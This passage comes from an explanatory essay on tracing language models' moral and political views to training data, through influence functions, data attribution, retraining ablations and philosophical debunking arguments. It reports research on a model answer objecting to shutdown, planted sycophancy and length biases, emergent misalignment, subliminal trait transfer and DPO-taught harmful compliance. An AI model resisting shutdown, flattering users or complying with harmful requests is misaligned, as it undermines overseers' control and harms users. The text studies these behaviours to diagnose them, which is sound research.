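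The other was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model might give both lower scores. To check, the researchers trained a much simpler model that could use only single words and sequences of two or three words. It showed a similar lean after training on the machine-written facts, but its results on the other three datasets were not clearly related to those of the reward models. Style may therefore explain the lean on one of the four datasets. The test does not rule out subtler differences in tone, which a model this simple would miss.

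One untested explanation is that Pythia learned in pretraining that certain political views tend to appear in the same kinds of text as accurate facts. If textbook-like writing leans left, then rewarding statements that resemble a textbook would also reward left-leaning opinions, whatever the arguments for them, and the resulting lean would be a training artifact. Fulay and colleagues suggest that knowledge of politicised issues from pretraining may have influenced the results for particular topics. Pythia's pretraining text is public, so someone could check whether it associates accurate facts with certain political views.

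Alternatively, some of the political statements may be better supported by evidence, though this explanation fits the table badly. Whether clean energy creates jobs is a factual question, and a reward model trained on truth should prefer the more accurate answer, whichever side it favours. Most economists doubt that rent control makes housing more affordable, for example, which counts against a policy popular on the left. But the truth-trained models leaned only slightly left on climate change, where the scientific evidence is very strong, and furthest left on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values.

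An investigator could test the factual explanation by including a concession about jobs in each statement: "Even if clean-energy subsidies cost jobs, governments should pay them" and "Even if clean-energy subsidies create jobs, governments should not pay them." A preference between these would be harder to attribute to the facts about jobs.

### Training and testing for even-handedness

A model can favour one side without stating an opinion, through its wording or how much help it gives. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. They matched 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to write for and against each. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower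 critique instead. On their account, a strong opinion need not be biased, just as someone who dislikes all animals equally has no bias against cats.

A grading model gave each pair of answers a score for similar rhetoric and each answer a score for helpfulness. Both are necessary, because a model could earn a high rhetoric score by hedging on everything, or a high helpfulness score by writing propaganda for whichever side the user requested. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward balance and helpfulness in Qwen3-14B, with about 1,000 training prompts:

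| Model | Similar rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model also valued the lives of people of different races more equally, which the training had not targeted. The results depend on what counts as balanced, however. Training gave the highest reward to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, both written by a language model, so any imbalance in the samples would pass into the trained model. Topics also differ in more than their politics. A fair historian might criticise Obama and Reagan to different degrees because they did different things, and a test that expects matching answers would count this as bias.

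Developers have also published tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic drew attention to its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 grading whether a model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models had instructions to be even-handed, but GPT-5 and Gemini did not, so the scores are not fully comparable.

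GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders. This eases the concern about using Claude as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do what the user asked.

Phan and colleagues later ran the same test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, but both scored about 40% on similarity of rhetoric, so equal helpfulness does not guarantee equal treatment. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, whereas Anthropic had reported 96% for Grok 4. The researchers also tried Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions on Claude models, which made the rhetoric more balanced but the answers less helpful by about as much.

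OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks a model about 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as its own and covering only one side. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. Phan and colleagues note that the test grades each answer alone and doesn't compare how much help the two sides receive. It could therefore miss a small difference in treatment that is visible only across many pairs of answers.

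Researchers can also ask users whether they see a slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral led more users to trust them. Perceived slant is a good measure of trust, but it is a poor guide to what caused the slant, since a user may see a slant in any answer they disagree with.

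### Why the political centre is not a measure of moral truth

A balanced answer can be wrong. In the United States of the 1850s, a compromise on slavery would have kept it legal in some states, and a model trained to find the midpoint between the parties would have endorsed that.

The centre also depends on time and place. The view that taxes should pay for everyone's health care counts as left-wing in the United States, but in Britain the Conservative Party also supports a tax-funded health service. A model could give the same answer in both countries and be slanted in only one. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus, and suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people deliberate and recommend policies. Deliberation is a better reason to trust a view than its position midway between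 two parties, though an assembly can also be mistaken.

Some moral questions don't divide the parties. Neither major American party campaigns against fish farming, so a model that condemns it might pass both the party-line test and the side-swap test even if the view came entirely from an unrepresentative pool of annotators.

A model's neutrality can also be a training artifact. Anthropic has trained Claude towards written traits, one of which is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. This training would make Claude reticent even if one side had the better arguments. Developers may still have good reasons for this training. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 voters in which brief conversations with language models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly a fifth of his supporters. Concern about that kind of influence would justify restraint even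 on questions where one side is right.

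## Finding the training examples responsible and retraining without them

Even when an investigator knows which training stage produced a moral view and who the annotators were, there may still be hundreds of thousands of examples that could be responsible. The direct way to measure one example's contribution is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. OLMo 2's DPO stage used 378,341 comparisons, so testing each one this way would take as many retrainings. Investigators instead use training-data attribution to estimate each example's contribution, then check the estimates by retraining a few times without the examples that seem to matter most.

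### The influence function

The classic estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. During training, each example pulls the model's weights in the direction that would make its own answer more probable. If training runs to its optimum, these pulls cancel out. Removing an example removes its pull, and the weights shift until the remaining pulls cancel again. The influence function estimates the effect of that shift:

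change in f ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the removed example, and f is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the log-odds that the model condemns fish farming. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases, and ∇f is the gradient of f. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the optimum, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Curvature matters because removing an example moves the weights further in directions where the loss curves gently.

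Suppose a reward model has a single weight, d, which is again the condemning answer's lead in score. It learns from ten comparisons, and condemnation won seven of them. The best fit is P = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Here f is d itself, so ∇f = 1. The slope of the loss for a comparison that condemnation won is −(1 − P) = −0.3. Each comparison adds P(1 − P) = 0.21 to the curvature, so H = 2.1 for all ten. Removing one comparison that condemnation won should therefore change d by −0.3/2.1 = −0.143. Retraining on the other nine gives d = ln(6/3) = 0.693, an actual change of −0.154.

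The table shows how the estimate does for other changes to the data:

| Change to the ten comparisons | Estimated d | True d |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one that favours condemnation | 0.704 | 0.693 |
| Remove one that favours the defence | 1.181 | 1.253 |
| Reverse one that favours condemnation | 0.371 | 0.405 |
| Remove four that favour condemnation | 0.276 | 0 |

The estimate is good for single comparisons but poor for the group of four. Without those four, three comparisons favour each side and the reward model has no preference, but the estimate still predicts that it prefers condemnation 57% of the time. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, each of which assumes that the curvature stays at 2.1. With only six comparisons left, the curvature is lower, so the weight moves further than the formula predicts. Recomputing the curvature for those six gives an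 estimate of −0.105, much closer to 0, but this requires a new Hessian for every group tested.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same pattern in real data. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets, formed 1,700 groups of examples in each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and compared the estimated effect of removing each group with the actual effect of retraining without it. The estimates ranked the groups almost correctly, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect. The researchers also showed mathematically that the estimates need not rank groups this well in general.

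A model's moral views probably depend on groups of training examples. If 2,000 comparisons all teach a model to condemn fish farming, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and each may get a low influence score even though together they are the whole cause. Influence scores can suggest which group to test, but only retraining without that group shows its effect.

### Influence in large language models

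H has a row and a column for every weight, so in a large language model with billions of weights it is far too large to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced H with an approximation that treats the network's layers as independent, and applied it to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had studied this way before had 300 million.

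One of their test cases was an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest, they shared its theme. The top passage came from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models seem to learn from what a text is about, so searching the training data for "fish" may miss much of what shaped a large model's view of fish farming.

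In the answers that Grosse and colleagues studied, the influence was also spread over a great many passages, so deleting the top few would have changed little. A score of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1.

They analysed only pretrained models, so the scores help explain how an answer became available to the model, but not why the finished assistant prefers it to another. They also searched only part of the pretraining text. Checking the scores against retraining would have taken too much compute, so they compared them with a more local quantity, roughly how the final weights would respond to a nudge from one example.

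In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly on most of their tasks. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached an optimum, and the definition of influence functions itself, since a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. The last problem would remain even if the computation were exact.

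### Finding slanted comparisons

The method looks more promising for reward models, where f can be the reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it by planting known biases. They made two altered versions of a set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, reversing 6.56% of the labels in one to favor longer answers and 4.17% in the other to favor more sycophantic ones. They trained a reward model on each version, then scored every comparison by how much it raised the model's error on trusted comparisons. In these, the better answer was also concise for the length test, or free of flattery for the sycophancy test.

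They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted comparison scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. The influence scores had an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods and 0.5 for guessing. They also caught more of the planted comparisons than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did when each method wrongly flagged the same share of untouched ones.

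An AUC of 0.711 still gives many false alarms when the bias is rare. A detector of about that quality might catch 60% of the planted comparisons while wrongly flagging 30% of the others. With roughly 625 planted among 15,000, it would flag about 4,700 comparisons, of which only 375, or 8%, would be planted. Accuracy can be much better at the very top of the ranking. When people reviewed the 100 comparisons that scored highest using the length test in the original, unaltered data, they judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged 38 of the top 100 to be correctly labelled, so high-scoring comparisons are worth reading before any are deleted.

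The result depends on the trusted set. Fifty comparisons were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when Min and colleagues drew them from a different dataset. Moral questions add another difficulty, because choosing trusted comparisons in which the defence of fish farming wins means assuming that the defence is right. An investigator who only wants to know what taught the model to condemn fish farming can avoid taking a position by using matched pairs in which condemnation wins, and finding which training comparisons make the reward model better at predicting that outcome.

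### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

Influence scores for a single answer may reflect the wrong features of it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and mentioned privacy and freedom of speech in passing. The standard influence function traced this answer to training material about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. An investigator studying a model's verdict on fish farming might similarly be led to recipes.

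Their solution is to change f. They take a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, and let f be the strength of the activity a(x) along that direction when the model reads a text x:

f = v · a(x)

The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, this version picked out training material about oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories, nearly all of it from the part of the data meant to be harmful.

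Kowal and colleagues checked their rankings by retraining two small models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was flawed, with flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Another model rated how malicious the retrained models' answers were. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the ratings substantially, and training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. The concept version did better than the standard influence function on all four datasets.

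They also derived two shortcuts. One scores an example by how far the model's activity on it points along v. The other first subtracts the activity for the answer the model would have given anyway, since training on an example can't change a model much if the model already answers that way. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the first shortcut and 142 with the second, compared with about 1,170 for the full method. The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. When it didn't, as with mathematical mistakes that made a model more malicious, the first shortcut sometimes failed completely.

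Choosing a concept to rank training examples by means making a hypothesis about what caused the moral verdict. The investigator could rank the same training data once by a direction for concern about suffering and once by a direction for sounding concerned, then retrain separately without the top examples from each list. If the model's condemnation of fish farming depends on tone, the second removal should weaken it more. Some examples would probably be on both lists, so the rest would have to differ for the comparison to be informative.

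Rankings also depend on the method. The concept version and the standard influence function, which share most of their mathematics, agreed only moderately on three of the four datasets, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their preferred claim. Investigators can guard against this by naming their method before seeing its results, or by reporting several.

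### A complete trace in OLMo 2

In the fullest published example, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unwanted side effect of DPO to the comparisons behind it and then retrained the model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had almost always refused a certain kind of harmful request before DPO, but sometimes complied afterwards. To produce the DPO data, 20 language models answered the same prompts and GPT-4o graded the answers. For each prompt, the highest-graded answer was labelled as preferred and one of the others, chosen at random, as rejected.

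Their method compares directions in the model's activity, much as the Olmo researchers did when predicting changes in values:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which the checkpoint before DPO refused and the checkpoint after DPO sometimes complied.
2. They ran both answers to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint, averaged its activity over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences is the direction of the change in behaviour, b.
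3. They found each comparison's direction, c, in the same way, from the activity for its preferred and rejected answers.
4. They ranked the comparisons by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

score = (b · c) / (|b| × |c|)

To check that b captured the behaviour, they added it to the earlier checkpoint's activity. The checkpoint then complied with up to 29% of the test requests, compared with none before.

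Ranking all the comparisons this way cost about $30 in computing. A gradient-based method related to influence functions cost $320, and having a language model rate the toxicity of every answer cost $500. Many of the top-ranked comparisons involved harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, so GPT-4o's grades had in effect taught the model to comply with such requests.

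Xiao and Aranguri then retrained from the checkpoint before DPO, either removing the top-ranked comparisons or reversing their labels so that the other answer won. Without any change to the data, the retrained model complied in 7.63% of its answers. The table shows the percentages after each change:

| Method of choosing comparisons | 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed:** at random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
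| Activity directions | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| **Reversed:** at random | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Activity directions | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 comparisons that the researchers' method ranked highest cut the behaviour by about 63%, and reversing them cut it by 78%. These were the best results for 30,000 comparisons, but the two methods that needed more computation did better when the researchers removed only 3,000.

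A good part of the 78% reduction had nothing to do with finding the right examples, because reversing 30,000 comparisons picked at random cut the behaviour by 35%. Reversing labels at random probably weakens everything DPO teaches. Consistent with this, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.5% after the random reversal, and by about as much after the targeted reversals. Compared with the random controls, targeted removal cut the behaviour by 57% and targeted reversal by 67%, a much smaller gap than the headline figures suggest.

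Removing 12,000 random comparisons raised the rate to 8.18%, while removing 3,000 or 30,000 lowered it slightly. Random removal should have little effect, so a swing of about a point may be due to chance variation between training runs. The published margins of error, mostly below half a point, account for the choice of test prompts but not for this variation. Every targeted removal did better than every random one, so the finding that targeted removal works is safe, but finer comparisons between the methods are less certain.

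The researchers got a larger reduction, 85%, by removing every comparison that included an answer from any of four source models. They chose the four whose preferred answers were most over-represented near the top of a ranking made with a variant of their method. Those four models supplied the preferred answer in more than 92,000 comparisons, about a quarter of the dataset, and the researchers don't report a control that removes a random quarter.

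Their approach can also reveal changes that nobody was looking for. They took a few hundred ordinary user prompts and a few hundred comparisons, measured how similar the model's change in behaviour on each prompt was to each comparison's push, and grouped prompts and comparisons with similar patterns. In one group, DPO had taught the model to use more bold type. In another, it had taught the model to write longer replies to greetings. A third group contained the harmful compliance. An investigator could run the same procedure on several hundred moral questions to find verdicts that changed together and the comparisons responsible.

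For fish farming, one would start with questions on which the model was noncommittal before DPO and condemned the practice afterwards. The direction b would then reflect every difference between the two answers, including tone and length, so it would be safer to compute it from answers matched on those features, as in the tests of the reward model.

### Designing the retraining

A ranking only suggests suspects, and the evidence comes from retraining. Suppose that an open model condemned fish farming in 32% of its answers before DPO and 75% afterwards. The investigator ranks the comparisons, retrains from the checkpoint before DPO with various changes to the data, and runs each version three times with different random seeds. These are invented averages:

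| Comparisons used in DPO | Answers that condemn fish farming |
|---|---|
| All | 75% |
| 10,000 removed at random | 74% |
| Top 1,000 removed | 69% |
| Top 3,000 removed | 58% |
| Top 10,000 removed | 41% |
| 10,000 reversed at random | 67% |
| Top 10,000 reversed | 18% |

DPO added 43 points. Removing the top 10,000 comparisons cancels 34 of them, while removing 10,000 at random cancels only 1, so the top-ranked comparisons account for about 33 points, or three quarters of the change. The random control is needed because removing any comparisons leaves less data and slightly weakens DPO's effect. A stricter control would remove low-scoring comparisons that match the top-ranked ones in length and subject.

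The rate fell gradually as more comparisons were removed, and this dose-response pattern makes an accident less likely. If the rate had stayed at 75% after 1,000 and 3,000 removals and then dropped sharply at 10,000, the cause might have been a cluster of comparisons that can replace one another, or the loss of something the ranking didn't measure.

Reversing comparisons, unlike removing them, trains the model toward the opposite view. In the example, this pushed the model to 18%, well below where it stood before DPO. In the small reward model with ten comparisons, reversing one comparison changed d by 0.442, nearly three times as much as removing it. Reversal is therefore useful for showing that a set of comparisons can move the verdict at all, and for correcting labels that are plainly wrong, but estimating how much of the verdict the comparisons caused in the original training requires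 removal.

Variation between random seeds limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6. A gap of 1 point, like that between the first two rows, could easily be chance, while a gap of 6 points is very unlikely to be. Running every condition in the table three times takes 21 DPO runs.

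The investigator should score the retrained model on different questions from those used to rank the training examples, since the model may have lost only its answers to the ranking questions. They should also run general ability tests and ask about unrelated moral subjects, in case retraining changed more than the one view. For example, the model may condemn fish farming less only because it now condemns everything less.

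Investigators can also choose which examples to remove based on their content. One group might be comparisons about farmed animals, and another might be comparisons where the winning answer showed more concern for people's suffering. If the verdict disappears without the first group, those comparisons taught it fairly directly. If it disappears only without the second, the model applied to fish something it had learned about people. The investigator should also remove both groups together, because if either one is enough to produce the verdict, removing one at a time would change nothing, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that neither contributed.

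An ablation can alter examples instead of deleting them. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) studied which features of training documents shift a model's reasoning about animal welfare. Evaluative and moralized versions of a scenario shifted the model more than concrete descriptions of its sights and sounds. An investigator who suspects that campaign material caused the view could therefore rewrite the documents as neutral reports of the same facts and retrain. If the view goes away, the model had learned it from the writers' judgments, and the facts alone were not enough to teach it.

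### Every answer has a most influential example

Ranking training examples by influence always puts some at the top, whatever the data. In the reward model with ten comparisons, removing any one of the seven favourable comparisons has an estimated effect of −0.143, and removing any one of the three unfavourable ones has an estimated effect of +0.333. The effects total −1 for the seven and +1 for the three, because the gradients of the two groups cancel at the optimum. Both groups therefore contain influential examples, and the three unfavourable comparisons have the largest individual effects even though they are outnumbered.

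A model with no view has influential examples too. If five of the ten comparisons had favoured each side, d would be 0, and removing one favourable comparison would have an estimated effect of −0.2, a larger change than in the lopsided set. The score measures how sensitive the model is to an example, so a high score doesn't show that the example explains why the model leans the way it does.

The researchers who tracked Olmo 3's values ran into this problem. After DPO, the model had begun to go along with users' delusions, so they used Xiao and Aranguri's method to rank the training comparisons. The top one rewarded complying over refusing, which seems to explain the change, but the bottom one rewarded refusing, and the ranking doesn't show why comparisons like the first had more effect. There may have been more of them, they may have resembled the test question, or the model may have learned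 a general habit of going along with requests.

A single comparison in which an annotator preferred a condemnation of fish farming is weak evidence that such comparisons caused the model's view, because a large dataset will probably contain one even if the view came from somewhere else. Better evidence would be that the comparisons as a whole favour condemnation, and that retraining without a defined group of them reduces the model's condemnation more than retraining without a random group does.

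### Narrow data can change broad values

A search for training examples on the same subject as a verdict can miss the ones that caused it, even if it finds every example on that subject. Kowal and colleagues built their tests on emergent misalignment, a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025). Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also behaved badly on unrelated questions.

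The Olmo 3 researchers saw something similar in models' values. Three copies of a small Llama model, each fine-tuned on harmful advice about a different subject (finance, medicine or sport), ended up with similar rankings of values. When the researchers trained an Olmo model on faulty code, some of its safety-related values fell. A method that used only the text of the examples failed to predict this, since the prompts were ordinary programming tasks, but one that used the model's own activity predicted it moderately well.

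A view about fish could come from comparisons about something else, just as the planted bias about jobs spread to films. If annotators consistently preferred stern answers about cheating in exams, the model might have become sterner in general, and removing every comparison that mentions animals would leave its condemnation of fish farming in place. Before searching by subject, the investigator should check whether the model's verdicts on unrelated matters shifted at the same stage. If they did, ranking examples by a concept such as sternness makes more sense than ranking them by topic. Kowal and colleagues found the shortcuts least reliable in this situation, so the gradient methods may be worth the extra computation.

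### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes no reader could find the cause by reading the training examples. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case of this, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student became fonder of owls. This happened when both models came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message that a reader could decode. Training a model to imitate another from the same base seems to move its weights towards the other model's and so transfer the other model's traits too.

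Many developers fine-tune models on text written by their own earlier models, so this could happen by accident. Suppose an earlier model condemned fish farming and wrote thousands of programming answers for training its successor. The successor might learn from those answers to condemn fish farming too. Removing examples by content would not help, and a ranking might assign about the same influence to every programming answer.

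Removing examples by source still works. The investigator can drop everything the earlier model wrote, as Xiao and Aranguri did with their four source models, and compare the result with that of dropping the same number of examples at random. A second test replaces the examples with new answers to the same programming questions, written by a model from a different family. If the verdict disappears with the new answers, although neither set mentions animals, it probably came from the earlier model.

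## Judging what a known cause shows about the view

Suppose retraining has shown which comparisons taught a model to condemn fish farming. That finding sometimes gives people good reason to dismiss the condemnation and sometimes doesn't, depending on the kind of cause. Philosophers have long argued over the same inference about human beliefs, where the objection usually begins "you only believe that because".

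### When a cause counts against a belief

Rejecting a claim because of its origin alone is the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives an example. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they are right, a critic still has to find flaws in Marx's reasons before rejecting his views.

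A cause of a belief can even be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, describes believing that a friend's new baby is a boy. Remembering that the baby's name is Owen both helps cause this belief and justifies it. In the same way, a model may condemn fish farming because its training examples taught it that suffering matters.

Other causes do count against a belief. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the result has no connection with the truth, and anyone who learns of the coin should stop trusting it. Kahane calls processes like this "off track" and sets out the debunking argument in two premises and a conclusion. Applied to a model, it runs:

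1. **Causal premise:** the model condemns fish farming because training rewarded answers that sound concerned.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that reward is off track, because it would have produced the condemnation whether or not fish farming is wrong.
3. **Conclusion:** the model's condemnation is no reason to think that fish farming is wrong.

The causal premise requires an off-track cause that leaves no room for a cause that responds to the truth, so an off-track factor somewhere in the view's history is not enough. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. In the invented retraining experiment, an off-track cause in the top-ranked comparisons would debunk most of the condemnation of fish farming that DPO added, but not the condemnation already present in 32% of answers before DPO.

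An investigator with the training data can test the causal premise by retraining the model without the suspected cause. Marx's biographers can't rerun his life without the skin disease, so their causal premise will always be a guess. The investigator can also test the epistemic premise by changing the facts of the case, as with the seaweed and the dogs in the tests of the reward model. If the verdict depends on the capacity to suffer, its cause was not wholly off track.

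Even a successful debunking argument only takes away one reason for a belief. As Kahane stresses, it does not show that the belief is false.

### How far confidence should fall

Investigators usually suspect a cause without having proved it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks how such a suspicion should affect the belief. She starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

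Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected a belief but has no bearing on its truth. Nearly every belief has some, so having one can't by itself make a belief irrational. In her view, an influence matters when it gives the believer good reason to think they have made a mistake, and this reason must be independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it.

Vavova illustrates this with an experiment in which people read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They then learn that a hidden message had primed half of them to read the data that way. A participant can't reply, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I wasn't primed," because that assumes what is in doubt. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would allow a similar reply. He held that people with good reasons for a belief may count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova answers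 that someone who learns they were hypnotized into a belief clearly should doubt it.

A developer can be in the participant's position. Suppose that one of two training runs contained a faulty batch of comparisons that makes any model condemn fish farming, and that nobody recorded which run produced the current model. Suppose also that a model from the clean run would condemn fish farming 90% of the time if it is wrong and 10% of the time if it isn't. For a developer who began with an open mind, a condemnation from the clean run would make it 90% likely that fish farming is wrong. With an even chance that the run was faulty, the figure is

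(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.95 / 1.50, or about 63%.

With a 30% chance that the run was faulty, the developer's confidence would be 72%, and with certainty that it was faulty, their confidence would return to 50%. A developer who already opposes fish farming is not justified in considering a clean run more likely because the model gave what they see as the right answer.

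As Vavova reads him, White thinks that such influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. If he is right, tracing a model's view to its cause in training would give no further reason to doubt it, since the initial survey comparison already showed that people disagree with the model. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, no one would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect. Her reply seems right for models. Several chatbots trained on the same comparisons might all agree, but that would not reassure anyone who knew the comparisons were faulty.

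Some moral questions may have more than one reasonable answer, and for those it is less worrying to learn that different training would have produced a different answer. But Vavova notes that an influence can also make people violate their own standards. The same would be true of a model whose stated principle is that equal pain counts equally, but whose answers give less weight to the pain of animals that rarely appear in its training data.

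### The annotators' views have causes too

If someone can debunk a model's view by tracing it to training, others can use the same kind of argument against the people who disagree with the model. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. People almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. Street suggests that if humans had evolved to live more like lions, men might think it natural to kill another male's young.

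Street argues against realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. If evolution has no connection with those truths, our moral judgments could be true only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. If realists say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. She proposes that judgments such as "help those who help you" led our ancestors to behave in ways that spread their genes, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. This explanation doesn't require any moral truths.

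Street argues that people can't rely on reflection to correct the moral judgments evolution gave them, because reflection only tests some moral judgments against others, and if most of them are contaminated, so are the ones used to make the corrections.

When a model gives animals more weight than its annotators do, the annotators' view is also open to a debunking argument. A preference for one's own species isn't among Street's examples, but she could presumably explain it in the same way. People who eat meat also have an interest in thinking that animals matter little, and Kahane lists self-interest among the common off-track influences.

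Finding a cause that casts doubt on people's view is not enough to show that the model is right. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer make a similar inference about the footbridge dilemma. They suggest that people refuse to push the man because an aversion to close-up violence evolved long ago, and they take this to support the utilitarian answer. Kahane objects that evolution also explains why people care about others at all. Someone who finds it arbitrary to help nearby children and ignore distant ones can become consistent by helping both or neither.

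He compares extending concern by reasoning to the case of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own yard. A critic tells the man that his yard is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, the critic's advice is no improvement. Similarly, if a model learned from its annotators to care about human pain and then extended this consistently to pigs, its view is only as sound as the concern it started from. Kahane (2014) makes the same point against Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *Evolution and impartiality*. If their evolutionary argument discredits favouring one's own, it also casts doubt on the belief that suffering is bad.

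When a cause affects only one verdict, the doubt need not extend to other moral views. Learning that a model prefers sparing pets because it habitually chooses the option labelled "(B)" can discredit that preference without casting doubt on the wrongness of cruelty. Most of the artifacts in earlier sections are this narrow, and retraining can show that they affected one verdict and not others. The sweeping version of the argument applies when every moral view shares the supposed defect, such as having come from human opinion.

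Street avoids scepticism by giving up realism and holding that moral truth depends on people's own attitudes. Kahane observes that evolutionary debunking then loses its force, since there is no truth independent of those attitudes for our moral beliefs to miss. On that view, a training artifact could presumably still lead a model into error, by producing a verdict that people would reject after careful thought.

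### Reasons that don't depend on the origin

Kahane separates whether someone's belief is justified from whether it could be justified. A model may have acquired its view of fish farming from a quirk of its reward model and then written a good argument for it. Making up the argument afterwards, as models often do, reflects on the model but doesn't make the argument worse. Readers can check the argument's facts and logic as they would anyone's.

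The origin of a view matters most when no further argument supports it. Evidence about fish nerves and behaviour can support the claim that fish feel pain, whatever led a model to make it. A judgement about how much an hour of a pig's pain matters compared with an hour of a person's is closer to a bare intuition. If only an intuition supports a model's figure for that comparison, and the intuition came from a reward for tone, Kahane's argument leaves little reason even to look for another justification.

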